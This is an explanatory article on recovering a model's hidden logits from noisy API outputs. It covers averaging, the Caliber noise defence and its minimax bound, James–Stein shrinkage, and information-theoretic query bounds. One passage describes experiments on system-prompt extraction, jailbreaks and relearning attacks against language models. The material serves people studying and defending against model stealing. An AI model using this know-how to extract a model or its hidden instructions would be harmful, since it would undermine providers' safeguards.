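# How many repeated queries it takes to recover a model's hidden logits from noisy API outputs

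## Hidden logits, noisy answers and repeated queries

Companies often sell access to their machine-learning models through an API, an interface that takes an input such as a photo or a prompt and returns the model's answer. Many APIs also return scores that show how strongly the model favours each possible answer. These scores help honest customers, but they also help anyone who wants to train a cheap copy of the model. A provider can obscure the scores by adding random noise, but someone who sends the same input many times can average the scores to cancel the noise. How much protection the noise gives therefore depends on how many repeats the averaging takes, and on whether a cleverer method needs fewer.

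### From logits to a label

A classifier that chooses among K answers computes K raw scores for each input, one per answer. Engineers call these scores logits. Suppose a model receives a photo of a cat and has four classes to choose from. Its logits, written z, might be 3.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog, 1.0 for fox and −2.0 for truck. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

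p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.662 | −0.41 |
| Dog | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.244 | −1.41 |
| Fox | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.090 | −2.41 |
| Truck | −2.0 | 0.14 | 0.004 | −5.41 |

The top label is the class with the highest score, here cat. An API that returns only the label withholds the rest of the table.

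A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. Each one equals the logit minus 3.41, the logarithm of the sum of the third column, so the differences between classes stay the same. Cat leads dog by 1.0 in both logits and log-probabilities. In ideal arithmetic, even a complete list of log-probabilities doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, because logits of 13, 12, 11 and 8 would give exactly the same probabilities. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding in a server's arithmetic can leak this level.

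Language models work the same way with far more classes. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) describe how the model turns a prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix to get one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The model uses those logits to pick the next token, often at random, and the user sees only the token.

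### Why scores help a copier

A student model trained on a photo labelled "cat" learns only the photo's class from the label, but from a larger model's probabilities it can also learn that the photo looks somewhat like a dog and hardly at all like a truck. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, based a training method called distillation on this extra information. In distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities of a large one. In their example, a good model shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still many times the probability of "carrot", and that ratio shows how the model generalises.

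In their experiments on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After a correction to one bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's scores on other digits. In speech recognition, a model trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels reached 44.5% accuracy. A model trained on the same 3%, but with probabilities from a model that had learned from all the data, reached 57.0%, compared with 58.9% for ordinary training on all the data.

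Distillation usually divides the logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. At T = 5, the four probabilities in the cat example become 0.35, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.13, and the small differences among unlikely classes begin to affect training. Hinton and colleagues showed that at very high temperatures, distillation amounts to matching the logits, up to the common constant. So anyone who has the clean logits (those the model computes before any noise is added) has everything that distillation uses.

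Hinton's group copied models it owned, but Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that an outsider could do something similar to a model behind a paid interface. A logistic regression with d input features has d + 1 unknown numbers, and the probability it returns is a known function of them, so about d + 1 queries give enough equations to solve for the whole model. When the interface returned only labels, extraction still worked but needed up to 100 times as many queries. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than with labels alone.

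Later work found that scores can carry specific knowledge. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), students trained on a teacher's probabilities learned facts that the teacher had memorised but the experimenters had kept out of the students' training data. The advantage of scores is less clear-cut for large language models. Copiers of closed models mostly train on the text those models write, since they can get nothing else. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) reports solid results from training on text, though combining text and probabilities does better than either alone. Copiers can therefore still learn a good deal from a model's text even if the provider hides its scores perfectly.

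### Noise as a defence

Removing the scores altogether would also take them from the customers who need them, so adding noise is a compromise. In the general form described by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, the provider adds a perturbation to the model's output, chosen to degrade the copy as much as possible and ordinary use as little as possible. The Caliber defence, proposed in *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adds an independent random number to each logit, but only for accounts that a detector has flagged. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that a provider cannot reliably tell a copier from a heavy but honest customer, and that a wrongly flagged customer is better off with noisy scores than with a ban.

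Adding noise to the logits also changes the top label in some answers. If the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each logit in the cat example, dog scores higher than cat in about 24% of answers. Less noise would flip fewer labels but would be easier to remove.

### What averaging achieves

The dog score's true value is 2.0, and each answer is off by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Four answers might be 3.1, 1.4, 2.9 and 2.2. Their average is 2.4, which is closer to the true value than most single answers would be.

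The general rule follows because the variances of independent errors add. The sum of M such errors, each with variance σ², has variance Mσ². Dividing the sum by M to get the average divides the variance by M², which leaves σ²/M. The typical error of the average, called its standard error, is the square root of that, σ/√M, or 1/√M when the noise has variance 1.

| Repeat count M | Standard error | Range that holds the average 95% of the time (Gaussian noise) |
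|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 to 3.96 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.02 to 2.98 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1.51 to 2.49 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.80 to 2.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.98 to 2.02 |

Halving the error takes four times as many queries, and each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many. The attacker doesn't need separate queries for each class, because every answer contains all K scores. The number of queries depends heavily on what the attacker wants to learn. Sixteen repeats are enough to learn that cat outranks dog, because the averages come out in the wrong order only about 0.2% of the time. An attack that needs the dog score to two decimal places takes roughly 10,000.

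All of this assumes fresh noise, meaning the provider draws new noise for every query, even when an input is repeated. The alternative is input-fixed noise. Boyle and colleagues compute theirs with a pseudorandom function, a keyed procedure that always gives the same result for the same input, but whose results look random to anyone without the key. If the noise on the dog score is 0.7, the API returns 2.7 every time, and averaging leaves the error at 0.7. Honest customers also benefit because the same question now gets the same answer.

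Input-fixed noise only blocks exact repetition. The attacker can still look for near-duplicates, which are slightly different inputs for which the model gives almost the same clean logits. A reworded prompt or a photo with a few altered pixels may be one. Each near-duplicate has its own noise, so averaging works again, with some extra error because the clean logits differ slightly. Wang and colleagues concede that a determined attacker can do this. How much effort it takes depends on how easily the attacker can find near-duplicates, which the 1/√M rule doesn't cover.

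### One input or a whole model

Averaging recovers the logits of one input. But someone copying a model wants a surrogate, a model that behaves like the original even on inputs nobody has tried yet. Researchers call building a surrogate from the API's answers "extraction". Tramèr and colleagues define success as close to 100% agreement with the original over the inputs of interest.

A copier can train on noisy scores without first recovering the clean logits for each photo. If clean logits take 16 repeats per photo, recovering them for 10,000 photos would take 160,000 queries. The copier could instead query 160,000 different photos once each and leave the noise in. A student model trained on noisy scores for many cat photos fits a pattern common to all of them, and some of the noise averages out across photos without any repeats. Needing many queries to recover one input's logits therefore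 doesn't by itself mean that copying the model takes many queries. For this reason, Wang and colleagues state that their bound on repeated queries concerns recovery and that "extraction is not that problem".

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the worst case

Suppose an attacker wants to reduce the average squared error on the dog score to 0.01. Averaging 100 fresh answers achieves this, so 100 is an upper bound on the minimum number of queries needed. The bound doesn't rule out a better method that needs only 50.

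A lower bound is a proof that no method, known or unknown, can guarantee the stated error with fewer than a certain number of queries. Experiments can't establish one, because even if ten attacks fail against a defence, the eleventh may still succeed. This matters to a provider because a published attack only shows what attackers can already do, while a lower bound, if its assumptions hold, shows how many queries any attacker must make, at a minimum, to guarantee that error.

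Proving this requires precise definitions of a method and of success. An estimator is any rule that turns the answers received into a guess at the true value. The plain average is an estimator, and so is a rule that ignores the answers and always guesses 2.0. The usual measure of an estimator's quality is its mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the guess and the true value, averaged over the randomness of the noise. For the plain average of M answers, this is σ²/M, whatever the true value is.

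Always guessing 2.0 is useless to an attacker who doesn't know the true score, even though it needs no queries and has zero error on the dog score in the example. If the true score were 9.0, the squared error would be 49. A more reasonable rule is to average four answers and halve the result, on the theory that most scores are near zero. With σ = 1, its mean squared error is 0.06 when the true score is 0, compared with 0.25 for the plain average. The error rises to 1.06 when the true score is 2.0, and it grows without limit as the true score moves further from zero.

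Statisticians therefore often judge an estimator by its worst-case error, which is its error at the true value where that error is largest. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve. The plain average has the same error, σ²/M, at every true value, so this is also its worst-case error. For fresh Gaussian noise, no estimator has a smaller worst-case error, and Caliber's bound uses this fact.

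A minimax bound limits the worst-case error an attacker can guarantee, so an attacker may still do better than the bound on some inputs. For example, the halving rule beats the average when the true score lies within about 0.87 of zero. An attacker who knows beforehand roughly what logits look like can exploit that knowledge, and if the true scores must lie in a known narrow range, the worst-case error is also smaller.

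The number of repeated queries needed also depends on the interface and the noise. Some APIs return the full list of noisy scores, some return a handful of log-probabilities, and some return only a label or a sampled token, from which an attacker has to infer the scores. The noise may be Gaussian or confined to a fixed range, and the provider may draw it afresh for each query or compute it from the query with a secret key. A repeat count proved for one combination can be far too high or meaningless for another.

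## Caliber's Gaussian noise and its lower bound

Caliber's design is simple enough to allow an exact repeat count. Its noise is Gaussian, and each of the K scores that a flagged account receives has the form

z′_k = z_k + ε_k, where the ε_k are independent with mean 0 and variance σ²

This requires K random draws per query and doesn't change the model. The provider chooses only σ, and Wang and colleagues devote most of their paper to that choice because the same σ degrades some models' outputs much more than others'.

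### Choosing the noise level

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, noise with σ = 3.55 cut the accuracy of two networks by different amounts, from 66.7% to 40.2% for ResNet-20 and from 73.0% to 55.2% for RepVGG-A0. Some models produce larger logits than others, and the same noise is less likely to change a prediction when the top logit leads the second by 4 than when it leads by 1.

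Wang and colleagues therefore measure the noise relative to the lead. They run the model on a validation set (inputs held back for checks) and subtract the second-highest logit from the highest for each input. The median of these margins is the margin scale S. The noise intensity is v = σ²/S², so at v = 1 the noise has a standard deviation equal to the median margin. In the cat example, where the margin and the standard deviation were both 1, dog came out ahead in about 24% of answers. A margin and standard deviation of 3.53 give the same 24%, because only their ratio matters.

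Other classes can overtake the leader too. Write g_j for the gap between the top logit and the logit of class j. The probability that the top label survives the noise is

π(σ) = ∫ φ(u) · ∏_j Φ(g_j/σ + u) du

where φ is the standard bell curve, Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x, and the product runs over every class except the top one. The variable u is the noise on the top class in units of σ. Each factor Φ is the chance that one competitor stays below the top class at that u, and the integral averages over u. For the cat photo with σ = 1, π comes to about 0.73. Wang and colleagues prove that π falls steadily from 1 towards 1/K as σ grows, which means that each level of agreement with the clean model corresponds to exactly one σ.

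Accuracy is less tidy than agreement, since noise sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. The paper gives upper and lower limits on accuracy that allow for this. At a setting that keeps 85% of the clean accuracy, the two limits lie 6 to 8 points apart on CIFAR-100 and 6 to 14 points apart on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions for language models. To hit a particular accuracy, the provider fits a curve:

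Ã = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (v/v₅₀)^p)

Here Ã is accuracy on a scale where 1 means the clean model and 0 means random guessing. The fit supplies three numbers: v₅₀ is the intensity at which accuracy has fallen halfway to its floor, p sets how steep the fall is, and c is the floor. Solving the curve for v turns a target accuracy Ã* into a noise level:

v* = v₅₀ · ((1 − Ã*)/(Ã* − c))^(1/p) and σ* = S·√v*

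Suppose a model scores 64% on 100 classes, has S = 3.53, and the provider wants flagged accounts to see 48%. Random guessing scores 1%, so Ã* = (48 − 1)/(64 − 1) = 0.746. With illustrative fit values of v₅₀ = 1, p = 1 and c = 0, v* would be 0.34 and σ* would be 2.06.

With a curve fitted to each model, the measured accuracy differed from the target by an average of 1.1% of the target value across 25 combinations of image model and dataset, and by 1.4% across eight language models. That is about as precise as a 2,000-question test set allows. A provider can instead reuse a curve fitted to other models on the same task, which requires only the new model's S. The average error then rises to 3.7% on CIFAR-10, 8.8% on CIFAR-100 and 8.2% on MMLU.

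S is a median, so v describes a typical input. Noise changes the label more often on inputs where the model was already unsure. At a setting that keeps three quarters of the clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, noise flipped the label on 42.6% of all inputs, but on 72.8% of the fifth with the smallest margins. The bound on repeated queries, however, is the same for every input.

### The bound and a worked example

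Suppose an attacker queries one input M times under fresh noise and applies some estimator ẑ to the answers. Wang and colleagues score the result by its worst-case normalised error:

v_eff(ẑ) = sup over z of E‖ẑ − z‖² / (K·S²)

The quantity v_eff is the attacker's squared error, averaged over the K scores and the noise, in the worst case over all possible clean logits z, divided by S². The formula uses "sup" because the error may approach an upper limit without reaching it. v_eff is on the same scale as the noise intensity v, so an attacker who uses a single noisy answer unchanged has v_eff = v.

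The first part of their Proposition 2 is the lower bound. Every estimator has v_eff ≥ v/M, and the plain average of the answers has exactly v/M. An attacker who wants to guarantee an error of v_use or less therefore needs

M ≥ v/v_use

queries on that input. The second part of the proposition covers input-fixed noise.

In their extraction experiments, Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100, with a median test-set margin of 3.53. Setting σ to 3.53 as well, to keep the arithmetic simple, gives v = 1. An attacker who can tolerate a v_use of 0.05 then needs 1/0.05 = 20 queries.

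| v_use | Least M | Standard error per score | Chance that the runner-up outscores the top class, at the median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.53 | 24% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.77 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.35 | negligible |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.11 | negligible |

An attacker who will accept a fixed error on each score needs the same number of queries whatever the margin scale S is. Both v and v_use contain a division by S², which cancels in the ratio, so v/v_use is σ² divided by the square of the accepted error. In the example that is 12.46/0.623 = 20. The provider still needs S to predict how the noise affects accuracy. K doesn't affect the number of queries either, because every answer contains a new reading of every score.

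### Why no estimator can guarantee less

The result is much older than Caliber. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013), a set of lecture notes based largely on the textbook by Lehmann and Casella, proves it for the mean of any number of Gaussian measurements. Both that proof and the one in the Caliber paper compare the worst case, which is hard to compute for all estimators at once, with an average that is easy to compute.

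The first step is to show that the attacker can throw away everything except the average. Take one score with true value z, answers y₁ to y_M, and average ȳ. A little algebra gives

Σ(y_m − z)² = Σ(y_m − ȳ)² + M(ȳ − z)²

With Gaussian noise, the probability of a particular set of answers depends on z only through the sum on the left. On the right, z appears only in the last term, alongside the average ȳ, so the scatter of the answers around ȳ gives no information about z. For example, answers of 3.1, 1.4, 2.9 and 2.2 average 2.4, and they support the same conclusions about the true score as four answers of exactly 2.4. The average is therefore a sufficient statistic, and the problem reduces to one measurement per score, with variance σ²/M.

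Now suppose the true logits come from a lottery. Someone draws each one from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance ρ², and the attacker knows this. Such a distribution is called a prior. The attacker has two pieces of evidence about each score, the average of the answers and the prior, and the best guess weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The precisions add up to M/σ² + 1/ρ², and the squared error of the best guess is one divided by that total:

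Bayes risk = 1/(M/σ² + 1/ρ²) = ρ²σ²/(Mρ² + σ²)

"Bayes risk" is the smallest achievable average error when the true value is drawn from a known prior. The lecture notes *Classical asymptotics in statistics* derive the same formula by a different method, with the noise variance set to 1.

An estimator's worst-case error is at least its average error under the lottery, because a maximum is never below an average. That average error is at least the Bayes risk, so the worst-case error of any estimator is at least ρ²σ²/(Mρ² + σ²) for every ρ.

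The last step is to let ρ grow. A small ρ gives a weak bound because an attacker who knows that all logits lie close to zero doesn't need many queries. In the example with M = 20, the lower bound on the normalised error is 0.031 for ρ = 1, 0.0497 for ρ = 10 and 0.049997 for ρ = 100. As ρ grows without limit, the bound approaches σ²/M, or 0.05 after division by S². Hoff points out that no single prior is enough to prove this limit. Any prior gives the attacker some information, which keeps the Bayes risk strictly below σ²/M, so the proof needs a sequence of increasingly flat priors.

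The plain average has a worst-case error of σ²/M, which equals this lower bound. So no estimator can have a smaller worst-case error, and the bound can't be raised. The attacker can compute the average without knowing σ.

### How much "every recovery strategy" covers

Wang and colleagues describe the bound as "holding for every recovery strategy rather than only the sample average". This is correct within the problem they define. The bound also covers strategies that seem cleverer than fixing M in advance, such as stopping once the answers appear to have settled.

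Deciding when to stop based on the answers so far doesn't help the attacker. Under the Gaussian prior, the posterior variance after m answers is 1/(m/σ² + 1/ρ²), which depends only on the number of answers, not their values. Varying the number of queries increases the error for the same average number. For example, stopping after 10 queries half the time and after 30 the other half averages 20 queries but gives a mean squared error of σ²/15, compared with σ²/20 for always making 20. The bound therefore also holds for the average number of queries, a small extension that the Caliber paper does not make. Wolfowitz (1950), in *Minimax Estimates of the Mean of a Normal Distribution with Known Variance*, proved that the classical estimates are minimax and that the approach also works for sequential problems, where the statistician decides along the way when to stop.

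The worst case covers all possible logits, including values as large as a million, but real attackers usually know something about the logits they are trying to recover.

#### What a good guess is worth

The proof discards prior knowledge by letting ρ grow. Keeping ρ fixed and solving the Bayes risk for M, a step which Wang and colleagues do not take, shows what that knowledge is worth. Requiring ρ²σ²/(Mρ² + σ²) ≤ v_use·S² gives

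M ≥ v/v_use − σ²/ρ²

So prior knowledge reduces the number of queries needed by σ²/ρ². The prior doesn't have to be centred on zero, because the same formula applies if the attacker has a separate guess for each logit and these guesses are typically off by ρ. The following counts use σ = S = 3.53 as before.

| Typical error of the guess, ρ | Queries saved | M for v_use = 0.05 | M for v_use = 0.01 |
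|---|---|---|---|
| No guess | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 20 | 100 |
| 3.53 | 1 | 19 | 99 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 8 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 49.8 | 0 | 51 |

Knowing roughly how large logits tend to be saves almost no queries. A guess about as accurate as a single noisy answer saves one query. But a guess that is typically within 1 of the truth cuts 20 queries to 8, and a guess within 0.5 is accurate enough without any queries. An attacker might get such a guess from a half-trained surrogate, or from a public model if the provider built its own model on top of it. A given guess saves a fixed number of queries, so it matters most when the attacker needs only moderate accuracy.

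These are averages, and they depend on the guess being as good as the attacker believes. With ρ = 1 and M = 8, the best estimator puts 39% of its weight on the answers and 61% on the guess. If the guess for a score is off by 3, the normalised error on that score is 0.29, compared with 0.125 for the plain average of the same 8 answers. The minimax bound applies to an attacker who is unwilling to take that risk.

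Some kinds of knowledge about the logits lower even the worst-case risk. Gregory (2025), in lecture slides on estimating many Gaussian means at once, gives the minimax risk when the true values lie within a ball of known radius. If the attacker knows that the K logits have a root mean square of at most r, and K is large, the minimax risk per score is close to r²σ²/(Mr² + σ²), which is the Bayes risk formula with r in place of ρ. The saving of σ²/r² queries, or 1.4 queries when r = 3, now holds for any logits within this bound, not just on average over randomly drawn ones. Language models constrain their logits far more tightly, because they compute tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter hidden state and so can produce only some combinations of them.

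#### Beating the average everywhere

With three or more scores, an attacker can do better than the plain average even without a guess, and can do so at every possible z. The method is the James–Stein estimator, which multiplies all the averages by a common factor slightly below 1. Write z̄ for the list of K averages and ‖z̄‖² for the sum of their squares. The estimate is

ẑ = (1 − (K − 2)(σ²/M)/‖z̄‖²) · z̄

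Shrinking helps because noise makes the list too long. On average, ‖z̄‖² exceeds the true sum of squares by Kσ²/M, and the factor corrects for part of the excess. Johnstone (1998), in *Oracle Inequalities and Nonparametric Function Estimation*, calls the result surprising, since it seems strange that pooling unrelated measurements should improve the estimates. He also gives a limit on the total squared error. With s² = σ²/M, the total is at most

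2s² + (K − 2)s²‖z‖²/((K − 2)s² + ‖z‖²)

compared with Ks² for the plain average.

With K = 100, σ = 3.53 and logits with a root mean square of 3 (so ‖z‖² = 900), the plain average of M = 20 answers has a squared error of 0.623 per score. The James–Stein error is at most 0.584 by Johnstone's formula, so an attacker using James–Stein can match the plain average of 20 answers with 19. The gain is much larger with a single answer, where the squared error per score falls from 12.46 to at most 5.43, which is lower than that of the plain average of two answers.

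The plain average is minimax even though the James–Stein estimator has a smaller error at every z. Hoff notes that the plain average isn't the only minimax estimator when there are three or more scores. As the true logits get larger, the shrinking factor approaches 1 and the James–Stein error rises towards σ²/M. The error stays below that level at every z, but its supremum is exactly σ²/M, so the lower bound still holds. At any particular z, the attacker can need fewer queries than v/v_use. For logits of ordinary size and a strict v_use, the difference is small, as the single query saved in the example suggests.

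#### Squared error and usefulness

The James–Stein estimate's smaller squared error may not help the attacker much. As long as the common factor is positive, the estimate ranks the classes in the same order as the plain average, so the top label is also the same. Only the softmax probabilities change, becoming slightly more even.

One estimate can be much more useful than another to someone copying the model, even if both have the same squared error. Suppose an attacker's logit estimates for the cat photo are all too high by 0.79. The softmax probabilities are still exactly right, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change them. If instead the cat estimate is too low by 0.79 and the other three are too high by 0.79, the squared error is the same, but the estimate for dog (2.79) is now higher than the estimate for cat (2.21).

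Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. For the plain average, they can translate v_use back into accuracy, because averaging M answers leaves Gaussian noise of intensity v/M, and the calibration curve shows how such noise affects accuracy. In the earlier illustration with v = 0.34, averaging 16 answers reduces the intensity to 0.021, and the accuracy of the averaged logits rises from 48% to 62.7%, close to the clean 64%. For any other estimator, the leftover error may have a different shape, and they use squared error as a proxy for usefulness. The bound therefore holds for squared error but doesn't by itself set a minimum number of queries for recovering a label or a usable set of probabilities.

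#### When the API returns log-probabilities

In Caliber's threat model, the API returns the noisy logits themselves. An API that applies softmax to the noisy logits and returns log-probabilities reveals slightly less, because it hides the logits' overall level. The worst-case error in estimating the full logits z is then infinite for any M, since the attacker can't rule out that every logit is higher by the same arbitrarily large amount.

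Copiers don't need the level, so a fairer target is the centred logits, meaning each logit minus the average of all K. An attacker can centre each answer in the same way, so the missing level no longer matters. Centring also removes a little of the noise, and the proof above carries over with K − 1 independent directions in place of K. The Caliber paper does not cover this case, but the bound becomes

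M ≥ (1 − 1/K) · v/v_use

if the error is still an average over K scores. With 100 classes the count of 20 stays at 20 after rounding up. With four classes it drops to 15, and with two classes to 10.

The attacker has to average the logarithms of the probabilities. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives the wrong answer because softmax is nonlinear, so the noise doesn't cancel out. For example, with two classes, a margin of 3.53 and σ = 3.53, the top class has a probability of 0.97 without noise, but the average of its noisy probabilities approaches about 0.75 as the attacker collects more answers.

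#### Repeats across several accounts

A provider can use the bound by limiting repeats, and Wang and colleagues suggest pairing Caliber with a detector that caps M. If v = 1 and nobody can query the same input more than 5 times, no estimator can guarantee a normalised error below 0.2. The cap must apply across all of an attacker's accounts, because 20 accounts that send one query each collect as many answers as one account that sends 20. The paper cites a report by the AI company Anthropic of distillation campaigns that used about 24,000 accounts. If even one account escapes the detector, the attacker can recover the logits exactly with a single query, because Caliber sends clean logits to unflagged accounts.

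## Bounds based on the information each answer leaks

Caliber's bound doesn't apply to an API that returns text or a single label. A more general method from information theory is to divide the amount of information the attacker needs by the most that one answer can reveal.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Someone who knows only that a photo belongs to one of four equally likely classes needs two yes-or-no questions to find the class, so the entropy is 2 bits. In general, a secret T that takes the value t with probability p(t) has entropy

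H(T) = Σ p(t) · log₂(1/p(t))

Conditional entropy, H(T|Y), is the average uncertainty that remains after the attacker sees an answer Y. If the answer always rules out two of the four classes, 1 bit remains. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(Y;T) = H(T) − H(T|Y)

In this example it is also 1 bit.

A logit can take any real value, so the sum over values becomes an integral over a probability density, and the entropy is written h. A Gaussian with variance s² has h = ½ log₂(2πe·s²). This number can be negative and means little alone, but differences between two such entropies still measure information. Suppose the dog score has a Gaussian prior with variance ρ² and the provider adds noise with variance σ². Using the remaining variance from the Bayes-risk formula, one answer leaks

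½ log₂(1 + ρ²/σ²) bits

If both variances are 1, that is half a bit. Doubling the noise variance reduces it to 0.29 bits.

### The theorem in *Bits Leaked per Query*

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply this idea to attacks on language models. An attacker sends N queries to learn a secret T, and may choose each query in the light of all earlier answers. (The letter is N here because the queries need not repeat one input.) Each answer depends on the query, the secret and some fresh randomness. I_max is the largest mutual information between answer and secret that any single query can produce. Their Theorem 1 states that an attacker who wants to be wrong with probability at most ε needs

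N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I_max

Here ε is the chance of a wrong guess, whereas Caliber's v_use is the size of an error. If each answer leaks half a bit and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 14 queries.

The proof first shows that N answers give at most N·I_max information in total. It then uses Fano's inequality, which implies that an attacker who is rarely wrong must have removed nearly all of the uncertainty H(T). Together these show that N·I_max is at least H(T) minus a small allowance for errors. The paper instead concludes that N·I_max is at least log₂(1/ε), which doesn't follow. If the secret is a fair coin flip and the API reveals it without noise, one query recovers it, but the paper's formula requires 7 queries for an error rate of ε = 0.01 and 20 for ε = 10⁻⁶.

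The exact formula also fails when the answers are noisy. Suppose an attacker knows that the score for "cat" is either 1 higher or 1 lower than the score for "dog", with equal probability, and that the noise on each score has σ = 1. One answer leaks 0.29 bits about which is true, so the formula requires 23 repeats for ε = 0.01. But averaging 11 answers and picking the higher score gives an error rate below 1%.

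The number of queries needed for a noisy yes-or-no secret like this one does grow logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks. Averaging takes 28 repeats for an error of 0.01% and 46 for 0.0001%, and each further hundredfold reduction adds only 17 or 18. Kaneko and Baldwin's second theorem describes an attacker who does better by adding up the evidence and stopping once it favours one side strongly enough. In the cat example, this takes five or six answers on average for ε = 0.01. Stopping early helps here, though not with squared error, because some runs of answers provide enough evidence sooner than others.

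For a secret with L equally likely values, the paper also gives a bound that does follow from Fano's inequality:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) · log₂ L − 1) / I

This version assumes that the answers are independent once the secret is fixed, as they are when each repeat of an input gets fresh noise. A hidden string of 100 random characters from a 64-character alphabet has 600 bits of entropy. If each answer leaks half a bit, an attacker needs at least 1,186 queries for ε = 0.01 and 1,198 for ε = 0.0001, so the length of the secret accounts for almost all of the queries.

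The proof needs more care when queries are adaptive, because a query that reveals little at first can reveal a lot later. Suppose the secret is a 10-bit room number and a 10-bit password, and the API reveals the password only to a query that names the right room. Other queries each reveal one bit of the room number. At the start, naming a room reveals only about 0.02 bits on average, less than the one bit from each of the other queries, so I_max is 1 bit. But after ten queries the attacker knows the room, and the eleventh reveals the whole password, so 11 queries reveal 20 bits. To cover adaptive attacks, I_max has to be the most that an answer could reveal given anything the attacker might already know.

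### What the experiments measured

Kaneko and Baldwin tested their formula on seven language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. In some attacks, the attacker tried to extract the system prompt, which contains the developer's hidden instructions to the model. In others, called jailbreaks, the attacker tried to get a harmful answer from a model that should refuse. In relearning attacks, the researchers made a model forget a set of Wikibooks articles, and the attacker tried to recover each article from its title. Attackers could make at most 2,000 queries. Depending on the run, they saw the model's text alone or with its logits, its written-out reasoning, or both.

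When attackers saw only text, a successful attack took about a thousand queries. Adding logits reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Logits therefore also help attackers who aren't trying to copy the model.

To measure leakage, the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the mutual information between what the attacker saw and whether the attack succeeded. They plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage on logarithmic scales, where a slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the queries. For two adaptive attacks, which revise their prompts in response to earlier answers, the average slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For attacks that only paraphrased a fixed prompt, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. The paper reports that none of the adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1, although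 its table lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, which is unsurprising among this many regressions.

These results support the inverse relation between leakage and queries for adaptive attacks. The regressions vary the leakage but not ε, so they don't test the log(1/ε) part of the formula. The attackers also didn't resend the same input to average out its noise. Estimates of mutual information tend to be too low, which makes the calculated minimum number of queries too high. A provider that bases its query limit on these estimates could overstate its safety margin.

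Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how randomly the models chose their words. Less randomness meant less leakage and more queries per attack, the opposite of the effect of reducing noise on scores. They attribute this to more varied text exposing more of what the model has stored.

### Recovering clean predictions from altered ones

Conditional entropy can also limit how closely an attacker can estimate a score. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) states such a limit as Theorem 3. It credits the result to Lemma 2 of *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) and to Thomas Cover's textbook *Elements of Information Theory*, which supplies the main step. The theorem and the lemma are the same inequality in different notation, and one line of *QUEEN*'s proof still uses *ModelGuard*'s notation.

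Let Y be the model's clean predictions for a batch of inputs, made up of d numbers in total, and let Ŷ be what the API returns. For any rule r that tries to recover Y from Ŷ,

E‖r(Ŷ) − Y‖² ≥ (d/(2πe)) · 2^(2h(Y|Ŷ)/d)

with h in bits. The more uncertainty the returned predictions leave, the larger the squared error must be.

The proof starts from the best possible guess, the probability-weighted average of all clean predictions that fit the answers. Its squared error is the sum of the remaining variances. For a given total variance, the entropy is highest when the remaining uncertainty is Gaussian and spread evenly over all d numbers, so a known entropy sets a minimum on the total variance.

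Tang and colleagues used this result to design a defence for image classifiers that return probabilities. They wanted to leave the attacker as uncertain as possible without changing the top label or moving the probabilities by more than a fixed amount. Their main version, ModelGuard-S, groups similar predictions and returns one representative per group, so the attacker can't distinguish predictions in the same group. They left random noise out of their analysis because an attacker with unlimited queries could average it away.

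They also found that grouping can leak information when queries are repeated. A simpler version always returned the nearest representative, but new representatives appeared as queries came in, so a repeated photo could get a different answer. When they sent 50,000 photos twice to a model trained on Caltech256, a collection of photos in 256 classes, 2,335 answers changed. For those photos, averaging the two answers reduced the mean distance to the clean prediction from 0.300 to 0.193. ModelGuard-S avoids this by keeping the representatives in order and always returning the first one that is close enough.

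The inequality motivates this design but gives no useful bound for it. Probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, which makes the entropy h of the full list minus infinity and the bound zero. Leaving out one class would fix that, but ModelGuard-S also returns the first prediction in each group unchanged, and one exactly known prediction makes the bound for the whole batch zero again.

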